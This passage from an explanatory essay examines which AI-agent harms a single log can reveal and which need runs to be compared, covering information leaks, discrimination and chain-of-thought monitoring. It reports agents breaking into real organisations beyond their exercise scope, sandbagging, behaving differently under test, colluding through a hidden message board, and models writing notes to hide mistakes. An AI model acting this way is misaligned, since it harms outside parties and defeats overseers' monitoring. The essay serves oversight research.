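However, the survey doesn't show that all guardrails check only single runs. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that repeats the agent's work with the user's task hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool call, instructions planted in an email or on a web page probably caused it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps the user's task but weakens any instructions in the data the agent retrieved. It then blocks the original tool calls that the agent no longer makes. This roughly doubles token use.

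Both systems compare runs, so the limit on single-run reviewers doesn't apply to them. But they look for planted instructions, and would probably miss a calendar leak that has another cause. When MELON hides the scheduling task, for example, the assistant would have no reason to propose a meeting, so MELON would find no matching tool call and raise no alarm. To detect the leak, a guardrail would have to keep the task and the free slots the same and change only the reason for the busy slot.

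The survey and the judge experiment also don't show how often agents leak in this way. Pandey and colleagues generated their leaky runs with a program that searches a simplified model of an agent for violations. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a similar task, they found no leak. The theorem holds even if such leaks are rare, but it would then matter less in practice.

### Two runs can differ by chance

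In Pandey and colleagues' paired test, the assistant's choice depended only on its inputs, so two different offers were enough to prove a leak. With a real agent, the same difference could arise by chance. A reviewer who reports a leak whenever two runs differ would be wrong about the coin-tossing assistant half the time.

Turning off a model's randomness doesn't fully solve this. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which an open-weight Qwen model received the same request 1,000 times. The model was set to always choose the most likely next token, but it produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

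The differences arose because a server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. The computer rounds after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one has the higher probability. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes the same effect in tests of code generation. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts when it used software that always adds the numbers in the same order.

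An operator who can't control the server this way needs repeated runs with each version of the secret. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

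## Does a longer or more detailed log solve the problem?

Repeated runs take time and money, so a better log would be convenient if it could replace them. An operator could make the log longer, to cover many sessions, or more detailed, to also record why the agent acted.

### Joining sessions into one record

What counts as one run is partly a choice. In Clarkson and Schneider's account, a new run begins when the observer resets the system. A chatbot without memory starts fresh with each conversation, but an agent with persistent memory carries notes from one session into the next. If nobody resets the agent, all its sessions belong to one run, so any requirement that relates two sessions is a requirement on a single trace.

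The choice of what counts as one run can change how a requirement is classified. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on average response time is a trace property if the average is taken within each run, but not if it is taken over all runs. If an operator treats a service's whole history as one run, a reader can calculate the average from the record and check it against the limit.

Joining sessions can also help with the scheduling assistant. Suppose it gets the same request on Monday and Thursday, and ten and eleven o'clock are free on both days. It offers ten on Monday, when the nine o'clock entry is an ordinary meeting, and eleven on Thursday, when that entry is a confidential interview.

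The operator could adopt a rule for the whole record. For all sessions i and j in it,

if lowᵢ = lowⱼ and D(hiᵢ) = D(hiⱼ), then α(obsᵢ) = α(obsⱼ).

This is the purpose condition, except that it compares sessions in one record instead of all the runs an agent could produce. It is therefore a safety property, and a reviewer can point to the two offers that violate it.

But breaking this rule doesn't prove a leak. Another assistant might alternate between early and late slots to vary the team's meeting times. It never uses the reason for the busy slot, yet it could produce the same record.

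In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove that this problem is general. They studied how outsiders can find out what a website does with visitors' data when those outsiders can't see its code or reset it. Any record the outsiders make could also have come from a harmless system that always gives the same sequence of outputs, so no analysis of this kind can prove a leak with certainty. A similar argument shows that it can't prove the absence of a leak either.

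Memory makes the sessions even harder to compare. On Thursday, the assistant may remember that on Monday a colleague turned down ten o'clock because it was too early, which would be a legitimate reason to offer eleven. If the operator counts memory as a permitted input, the two sessions no longer have the same inputs. Since memory keeps growing, perhaps no two sessions ever will, and the rule would never apply. If the operator ignores memory, the rule applies but raises false alarms when an assistant has learned something between sessions.

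Joining all of an agent's sessions into one run leaves no second run to compare it with. Tschantz and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed experiments on Google's advertising. Treating Google as a single unit would have left them nothing to compare it with, so they had to divide their interactions with it into several units.

### The run that never happened

Comparing the Monday and Thursday sessions was informative because the secret changed between them. But many secrets, such as a PIN or a chronic illness, rarely change, so the log has no second value to compare.

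Tschantz and colleagues compare this to testing a drug on a mouse. A scientist can see what happens to the mouse with the drug or without it, but not both. If the mouse gets the drug and dies, the scientist can't tell from that mouse alone whether the drug killed it or it would have died anyway.

A scheduling assistant that always follows a fixed rule for choosing between ten and eleven has four possible rules:

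| Rule | Offer if there is an ordinary meeting | Offer if there is an interview | Leaks the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten | 10 | 10 | No |
| Always eleven | 11 | 11 | No |
| Eleven only for interviews | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| Ten only for interviews | 11 | 10 | Yes |

Suppose the log covers only days with an interview, and the assistant offered eleven every time. "Always eleven" and "eleven only for interviews" both fit the log. A thousand more days with interviews wouldn't rule out either one, but a single day with an ordinary meeting would.

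Even if the secret does change, an ordinary log may not contain two cases that match in everything the agent is allowed to use. A working week with eight one-hour slots a day has 40 slots, each free or busy, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible patterns. If all patterns were equally likely, the assistant would have to handle about 1.2 million requests before it was more likely than not that two had the same pattern. Patterns repeat far more often in real calendars, but a useful pair must also have the same task and different reasons for the busy slots.

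Analysts can sometimes do without exact matches by adjusting for other influences. For example, a user might ask for later meetings in weeks when they have interviews. The assistant would offer later slots in those weeks even if it ignored the interviews, so an analyst should compare only weeks in which the user made the same request. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, a theoretical paper from 2008, describes such a method and notes that it requires observations of all relevant combinations. If the user always asked for later meetings in interview weeks and never in other weeks, an analyst couldn't separate the effect of the interviews from that of the request, however long the log was.

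### Writing probabilities into the log

A more detailed log can help in cases where logging more sessions doesn't. In the theory, a state can contain any information. Clarkson and Schneider show that each state could include the probability of every possible next step, so that a trace records what the system might have done as well as what it did.

This is enough to separate some agents that look identical in an ordinary log. Suppose three assistants have each just offered eleven on a day with an interview:

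| How the assistant chooses | Ordinary log | Log with probabilities | Leaks the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | Offered 11 | Offered 11, probability 50% | No |
| Offers eleven in 90% of runs with an interview and 10% with an ordinary meeting | Offered 11 | Offered 11, probability 90% | Yes |
| Offers eleven in 90% of runs, whatever the reason | Offered 11 | Offered 11, probability 90% | No |

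The probabilities distinguish the coin-tossing assistant from the leaky one. But the leaky assistant still looks the same as the one that simply prefers late slots. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know how likely eleven would have been if the meeting had been ordinary. Probabilistic noninterference requires this comparison even when every state records its probabilities.

If the log also stated the assistant's complete rule, including the probabilities for both reasons, one trace would be enough to find the leak. This doesn't contradict the theorem about reviewers of single runs, because a truthful list of the agent's other possible behaviours rules out the harmless agent that the proof relies on. For agents that act at random, Pandey and colleagues explicitly assume that the reviewer doesn't have the agent's full set of probabilities.

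However, a reviewer who sees that the two probabilities differ is comparing two runs, one observed and one calculated.

For ordinary software, an analysis of the code can sometimes work out what the program could do on other inputs. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) applies this to data minimisation, the principle that a program should collect only data it uses. A log shows which data the program collected but not whether the program used it, because a program uses a piece of data only if changing it could change the result. The paper's monitor therefore combines the runs it observes with an analysis of the code. When the analysis isn't precise enough, the monitor gives no verdict.

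The practical way to find out what a language-model agent would do with a different calendar is to run the model on that calendar. Access to the model's output probabilities can reduce the computation needed, because one calculation may replace many repeated samples, but the calculation is still needed for both versions of the secret.

Output probabilities can also mislead, because a language model calculates them one token at a time. Suppose the assistant picks a slot at random while reasoning and writes "eleven would work well". It will then almost certainly offer eleven in its message, so a log of the probabilities for the final message would show near certainty even though the choice was random.

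Recording the model's internal calculations has a similar limit. Researchers can sometimes tell from them whether a model is representing a particular fact, such as that an appointment is an interview. But the assistant has just read the calendar, so it may well represent this fact even if the fact doesn't affect the offer. To test for an effect, researchers can alter the representation and see whether the offer changes, which again requires a second run.

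### Does written reasoning name what changed the answer?

The most readily available record of why an agent acted is its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If the scheduling assistant writes "nine o'clock is an interview, so I'll leave a gap and offer eleven", a reviewer has good reason to raise an alarm after reading that one log.

Logging an agent's chain of thought does help in practice. Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitoring chains of thought has proven effective for detecting misbehaviour, but may be fragile as training methods change. It works for leaks only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it mentions the factors that influenced the decision.

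Young (2026) tested this in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints that favoured the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it favoured. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model had acknowledged in its reasoning that its answer depended on the hint.

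| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

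Young left the sixth hint, which changed the order of the options without adding any text, out of this analysis. Across the other five, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 changed answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently more faithful.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which searched for keywords and used three other models to judge unclear cases, gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. A keyword search would count a mention of the professor's opinion as an acknowledgement, even if the model never admitted following that opinion.

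The hints' wording may matter too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had found 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge's definition was broader, and that the model may have been updated between the studies.

Which text the log keeps also matters. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An operator who stores only the final answers would lose most of the evidence.

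Models' reasoning may be becoming less useful to monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text.

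### Measuring faithfulness takes a second run

Young could measure faithfulness only by comparing runs with and without a hint. If a log shows a hint, an answer that matches it and reasoning that never mentions it, the model may have concealed the hint's influence, or it may have reached the answer independently and had nothing to acknowledge. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses the same definition of influence as Young for this reason. Under that definition, an answer that matches the hint counts as influenced only if the model gave a different answer without the hint.

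Since an answer may also change by chance, researchers can run the prompt repeatedly with and without the hint. This shows how much the hint changes the model's answers overall, but not which individual answers it caused. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how much uncertainty this leaves about a monitor that reads the reasoning.

Let p₁ be the share of runs with the hint that give the hinted answer, and p₀ the share without the hint. At least a fraction

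R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the hinted answers in the first group must be due to the hint. Let T be the share of all hinted answers in that group for which the monitor reports an influence. The share of the answers actually caused by the hint that the monitor detects then lies between

(T + R − 1)/R and T/R,

or between 0 and 1 where these values fall outside that range.

For example, suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and 40 of 100 without it. The hint caused at least 40 of the 80 answers. Suppose also that the monitor reports an influence in 48 of the 80. If the hint caused exactly 40, those 48 could include all 40. They could also include only 8 of them, plus the 40 answers the model would have given anyway, so the monitor's true detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

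More runs don't necessarily narrow this range. It shrinks to a single value if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, because the hint then caused every hinted answer. The difference between 40% and 80% is enough to show that the hint has an influence, despite the uncertainty.

The range matters when developers try to train models to explain themselves better. Fu and colleagues tested three training methods, which generally improved scores based on both ends of the range. But in one test of Qwen3.5-4B, the score based on the upper end rose by 12.45 points while the score based on the lower end fell by 6.22. That test therefore doesn't show whether the monitor got better at detecting the hint's influence.

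### Plausible reasons for opposite decisions

Planted hints are easy to name because each adds something conspicuous to the question. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences more like those in an agent's ordinary work. They gave models pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a justification.

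In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the two decisions differed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

Mentioning an attribute doesn't show that it mattered, either. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' demographics, but in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A reviewer can't tell from one log whether they affected the decision.

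The reasoning can also look much the same when the decision changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. After the researchers removed the statements about what the answer was based on, the texts were 96% as similar as those from pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly more when its answer changed.

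In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan pairs, the two applications had identical finances, including the same debt-to-income ratio. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the ratio was too high, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed it. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who read only that application.

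## Which other harms by AI agents show only when runs are compared?

Someone who read only the rejected loan application would have had no reason to object to the rejection. The problem was that the same finances led to an approval in another run. Discrimination, like the leaking of secrets, can therefore occur even when every log looks acceptable on its own.

### Hold one trace fixed

Two agents can produce the same trace in one run but behave differently in their other runs. If that trace could be harmful coming from one agent and harmless coming from the other, a reviewer needs to know about other runs. Otherwise, the harm is a trace property and one log is enough.

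If an agent deletes a customer's database without permission, nothing it does in other runs makes this acceptable. But suppose an agent rejects a job application from someone called Jamal. If it would have accepted the same application from someone called Greg, it discriminated against Jamal. If it would have rejected Greg too, the name made no difference. The log of Jamal's application could be the same in both cases.

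Whether a harm shows in a single run depends on how one specifies it. "The password appears in the output" is a trace property, because a reader can search the output for the password, but "the output depends on the password" is not, because an output can depend on the password without containing it. A company could also define a wrongful rejection in several ways. If it forbids the agent to reject anyone who meets the listed requirements, one run can show a violation. If it forbids the agent to reject anyone it would have accepted under another name, showing a violation takes two runs. If it forbids the agent to reject one group more often than another, showing a violation takes many runs.

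*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) gives robustness as another requirement that nobody can judge from individual runs. A small disturbance doesn't change a robust system's behaviour much. For an agent, the disturbance could be a harmless rewording of the request.

| Harm | Runs needed | How a reviewer could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes files without permission | One | Find the deletion in the log |
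| Sends a credential to an outsider | One | Find the message that contains it |
| Uses an account without permission | One | Compare the log with the list of permissions |
| Invents a figure and presents it as data | One | Look for the figure's source in the log |
| Lets a secret influence what it discloses | Two | Change only the secret |
| Rejects an applicant it would have accepted under another name | Two | Change only the name |
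| Changes its answer to match the user's opinion | Two | Change only the opinion |
| Behaves better when it sees signs of a test | Two | Change only the signs |
| Gives a different result for a reworded request | Two | Change only the wording |
| Slightly favours one company's products | Many | Count its recommendations |
| Gives one group worse service on average | Many | Compare the averages |
| Does poor work on purpose | Disputed | Depends on what "on purpose" means |
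| Secretly coordinates with other agents | Disputed | Depends on whether they exchange messages |

For harms that the table lists as needing two runs, a reviewer may have to repeat each version of the request many times if the agent acts partly at random, but can still identify the request on which it goes wrong. By contrast, a slight preference for one company's products may be visible only in the totals, even if no single recommendation is clearly a mistake.

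A single log can still contain evidence of a relational harm. If an agent writes that an applicant is too old, a reviewer can object on the basis of that sentence alone. But the absence of any mention of age is only weak evidence that age played no part, because models often leave out what influenced them.

### Applications that differ in one respect

Fairness researchers call the two-run requirement on decisions individual fairness. In its simplest version, which *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) gives, an algorithm is individually fair regarding a protected attribute, such as race or age, if it gives the same output for cases that differ only in that attribute. For an agent, this means that for all traces t and t′,

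if rest(t) = rest(t′), then decision(t) = decision(t′),

where rest(t) is everything in the application except the protected attribute.

Requiring that a protected attribute not change a decision is noninterference, with the attribute in place of the secret. Teuber and Beckert (2023) show in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that software for proving that a program leaks nothing can also prove that a simple lending program is fair. The attribute doesn't have to be secret, so a lender may know an applicant's age as long as it doesn't change the decision. *CertiFair* (2022), which deals with neural networks, concludes that individual fairness is not a trace property, because a counterexample requires comparing the outputs for two inputs.

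An employer could instead forbid the agent to use the attribute at all. A reviewer can check part of that rule in a single log by looking for a step where the agent opened the field with the applicant's age. But the agent might work out the age from the year of graduation. A paired test can miss this too, because if the tester changes only the stated age, an agent that relies on the graduation year will make the same decision twice and pass. The tester therefore has to decide what else should change with the attribute. Teuber and Beckert first assume that the attribute is unrelated to everything else in the application, and later replace this assumption with a model of how the attribute affects the rest.

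Some differences in treatment may be justified. In one of Teuber and Beckert's examples, a lender requires a higher credit score from people close to retirement, who have less time to repay. A score of 8 is enough for everyone, while a score of 6 or 7 is enough only for applicants under 60. The condition applies to two applications only if they fall in the same category. One category contains people aged 60 or over with a score of 6 or 7, and the other contains everyone else. With a score of 7, applicants aged 40 and 50 must get the same decision, but applicants aged 40 and 65 may get different ones. Like declassification, the categories specify what information about age may affect the decision, and an auditor can question whether they are reasonable.

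For decisions that involve chance, *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) uses a definition by Dwork and colleagues, under which the more similar two people are for the task, the less their probabilities of each outcome may differ. If two applicants differ only in their names, which are irrelevant to the job, they should have the same chance of an interview.

A single pair of runs is weak evidence of whether an agent favors one name over another. Suppose a screening agent accepts an application 80% of the time under one name and 60% of the time under another. Its two decisions will differ in 44% of pairs. A fair agent that accepts the application 70% of the time under either name will give different decisions in about 42% of pairs. The two agents can be distinguished by the direction of the differences. In 100 pairs, the unfair agent will accept only the first name about 32 times and only the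 second about 12 times, while the fair agent will do each about 21 times.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of résumés

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this comparison on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applications for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only the names differed: one came from a list of distinctively White names and the other from a list of distinctively Black names. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

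The method comes from field experiments in which economists sent invented applications to real employers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls such audits the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, because the comparison is part of the design. In one of the largest audits, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies, applicants with White names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often.

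Five of the 14 models show the range of results:

| Model | Pairs where only the White name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes | Pairs with different decisions | Gap in favour of White names, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 (could be chance) |
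| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 (could be chance) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that favoured White names. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many models. The other four had no clear gap. In the gender test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and ten of the 12 newer models that completed the test favoured women, by as much as 5.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku.

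GPT-5.4-mini treated the two groups almost equally on average, but it gave different answers in 1,775 pairs. If its decisions depend only on its input, each of these pairs violates individual fairness, because only the name changed.

It's harder to say that race caused these differences. Gao and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, but Thinking Machines found that this doesn't always make answers repeatable. The two names in a pair also differ in more than the race they suggest. Gao and colleagues report no control pairs with two names from the same list, so perhaps two White names would have led to different decisions just as often. The nearly even split between 871 and 904 fits that explanation.

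The average gap is better evidence, because chance differences should go in both directions equally often. GPT-3.5-turbo decided 1,396 pairs differently, and 953 of those differences went in the same direction. An even split would be 698 each way, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 40.

A reviewer could not have found the harm in the log of any single decision. Each log contains an application and the word "yes" or "no", and a reviewer who thinks the applicant is borderline could accept either answer.

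### Equal averages and unequal treatment

A requirement on group averages compares many runs at once. For two groups A and B and a small tolerance ε, it says that

|rate(A) − rate(B)| ≤ ε,

where the rate could be the share of applicants who get an interview, or the average quality of the help that users receive. Like a limit on average response time, it concerns runs that nobody has seen yet, so a sample of runs can provide strong statistical evidence but no logical proof.

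Gemma-4-31B's results show why this takes so many runs. The model treated the Black and White names differently in only 547 of 24,024 pairs. A sample of 100 pairs would contain about two such differences on average, too few to show a pattern. An 80% chance of detecting a gap like Gemma's by the usual statistical standard would require roughly 4,000 pairs. The effect is small for any one applicant, but if a million people with Black names and a million with White names applied, those with White names would get about 6,700 fewer interviews.

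The requirement on averages can hold while the one on pairs fails. Teuber and Beckert give an example that works like this, with two groups, two equally common credit scores and a lender that approves the following applications:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Approved | Rejected | 50% |
| Group 2 | Rejected | Approved | 50% |

Both groups have the same approval rate, yet every applicant would have got the opposite decision if they had been in the other group. An auditor who looked only at the approval rates would miss this.

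A lender that looks only at credit scores satisfies individual fairness, which compares pairs of runs, but if one group has lower scores, a smaller share of its members will get loans. Teuber and Beckert prove that individual fairness guarantees equal rates across groups when group membership is unrelated to the other information the lender uses. Otherwise, the two requirements can conflict, and an operator has to decide which one to enforce.

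### Answers that follow the user's opinion

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a contract can be cancelled at 30 days' notice, and adds that they think it can. The contract requires 60 days, and the agent answers yes. A reviewer who has the contract can see that the answer is wrong, but not whether the agent misread the contract or went along with the user. To find out, the reviewer needs to see what the agent says when the user gives no opinion or the opposite one.

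Many questions have no document, such as a contract, to check the answer against. If a user asks whether a business plan is promising, yes and no may both be defensible. Only a comparison of runs can show that the agent would have given the opposite answer to a user who doubted the plan.

As a relation between runs, the requirement is that for all traces t and t′,

if question(t) = question(t′) and evidence(t) = evidence(t′), then claim(t) = claim(t′).

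Here evidence(t) contains any relevant facts from the user or from documents, and claim(t) is what the answer asserts, regardless of tone. This has the same form as Pandey and colleagues' purpose condition, with the user's opinion as the part that must not influence the claim. An agent should change its answer if the user points to a clause it had overlooked. It may also word a disagreement more gently when it knows that the user will be disappointed. The boundary between opinion and evidence can be hard to draw when the user is an expert, because an expert's opinion is some evidence.

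Young's study of hints measured something close to this. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the models switched to the professor's wrong answer in 34% of cases. Some of these switches may have happened by chance, but most can't have, because another hint changed only 11% of answers, including any chance switches. The rate could well be different for an opinion that came from an ordinary user rather than a professor.

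An answer can also depend on who will read it. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about a cyberattack it had carried out, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Someone who read only one of the answers might have thought it was sincere.

### Acting differently under test

Developers rely on tests to predict what an agent will do in real use. The tests lose much of their value if the agent behaves well only when it notices that it is in one. A first attempt at a requirement is that for all traces t and t′,

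if task(t) = task(t′), then conduct(t) = conduct(t′),

where conduct(t) records whether the agent kept to its limits, and signs of a test may be present in one run and absent in the other.

In the hiring audit, researchers can write the same application with two names, but in this comparison every run they set up is a test. They can remove the signs of a test and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

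The requirement is also too strict for some tasks. In a cybersecurity exercise, the agent is supposed to break into a practice machine, but it should act differently if the machine turns out to belong to a real company. A better version requires only that, if two runs have the same task and one has clearer signs of real consequences, the agent does no more harm in that run than in the other.

Four incidents in 2026 gave Anthropic a reason to examine this. Claude models were doing security exercises that required finding hidden text on a target machine. They had been told that they had no internet access, but an error in the setup had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model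 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded from statements like this that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the exercise. It later tested this explanation by restarting the model from specific points in the log and editing the evidence it saw. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, clearer signs that the target was real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote.

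The same method gave different results for the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model, used only inside Anthropic, had stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real. But it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so the responsible decision recorded in its original log may have been luck.

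Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the 30% doesn't measure how often they would attack a real company.

Mythos 5 did fairly well by the directional requirement alone, since clearer signs that the situation was real didn't make it more harmful. But it attacked a system that nobody had allowed it to attack, which is visible in a single log.

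### Poor work that looks like a mistake

An agent that wants to avoid or sabotage a task could do it badly and let the result pass for a mistake. Suppose a developer asks an agent to review some code, and the agent misses a bug. The log shows the bug and the agent's approval, but not whether the agent could have found the bug, because ability is a matter of what the agent does in other runs.

This suggests a two-run version of the harm, in which the agent does worse because of a feature that shouldn't affect its performance. A tester could give it the same code twice, once as part of an ordinary web page and once as part of a tool for monitoring AI agents. If the agent finds 90% of the bugs in the first case and 50% in the second, lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. One missed bug in the monitoring tool would be weak evidence, since the agent also misses one in ten in the web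 page.

The rates don't reveal whether the agent does this deliberately, because they would be the same if the word "monitoring" merely distracted the model. More runs can identify which features lower the agent's performance, and so rule out some explanations, but they may never show what the agent intended.

Sometimes a single log reveals the agent's intention because the agent writes it down. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes notes that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol left for itself during training. OpenAI said the notes were meant to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour. In one of them, the model told itself to be transparent only if someone asked. A reviewer who reads such a note doesn't need a second run to see the intention. Without the note, the same hidden mistakes could have looked like ordinary oversights.

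### Agents that work together

Whether a single run can reveal coordination between agents also depends on how they coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had turned an internal store for software packages into a message board. They left files there for each other, shared ways to reach the internet and divided up the work.

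Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the attack. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

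The rule that an agent must not contact agents on other tasks is a trace property. Each agent's log contains the messages it read and wrote, so any one of these logs could have revealed a violation. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on July 5 didn't know the board's significance.

The size of the operation appears only in the combined logs, but measuring it doesn't require comparing them with runs that might have happened. Because the agents were all active at the same time, an investigator can treat their combined logs as one long trace. A rule such as "no group of agents may together download more than 1% of a database" is a safety property of that trace, even if each agent stays far below the limit.

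Coordination without messages is harder to detect. Suppose one copy of a model writes insecure code and a second copy approves it. The second copy may be protecting the first, or it may have missed the problem because both share a blind spot. An investigator couldn't tell which from the two copies' logs, even by reading them together. But a tester can give the second copy the same code and say that a human wrote it. If it now rejects the code, the supposed author influenced its verdict. If it approves the code again, a shared blind spot is the more likely explanation.

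### What one log showed in the incidents of 2026

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did things that nobody had authorised or wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) and an earlier article by Forlini describe about half of them. In each case they describe, the main misconduct is visible in one agent's log. The same is true of Anthropic's four incidents.

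| Incident | What one log shows | What takes more logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | The upload and the use of stolen credentials | Whether clearer signs of a real target would have stopped it |
| Anthropic's internal model breaks into outside accounts and then stops | The break-in and the decision to stop | That it usually carries on |
| An OpenAI model downloads 24 years of hospital data | How it got around the website's access controls | Nothing essential |
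| A GPT-5.6 Sol model pays with someone else's cryptocurrency | The payment, and the model's doubts about it | Nothing essential |
| An early version of Astra writes that it has no duty to be subservient | The note | That it wrote such notes 27 times |
| OpenAI agents share a message board | The messages that one agent read and sent | How many agents took part and who organised them |

Other reports fit the same pattern. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes deletions without users' consent, which a log of the commands would show. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) describes another message board, where the agents posted on a website outside OpenAI.

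A log can contain evidence of harm that nobody notices soon. The four cases that OpenAI added in October all happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. In the hospital case, an automated grader had read the agent's work but didn't consistently mark it as a problem. A reviewer can also misread the evidence. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 attack because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Reading single logs more thoroughly would have helped a great deal with harms like these.

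### Searches that read one log at a time

We can't estimate from these incidents how common relational harms are, because the companies mostly looked for harms visible in a single log. In the clearest example, Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This was a sensible way to look for break-ins, but if a hiring assistant had treated applicants differently by name in a million of those transcripts, that difference would not have caused the search to flag any of them.

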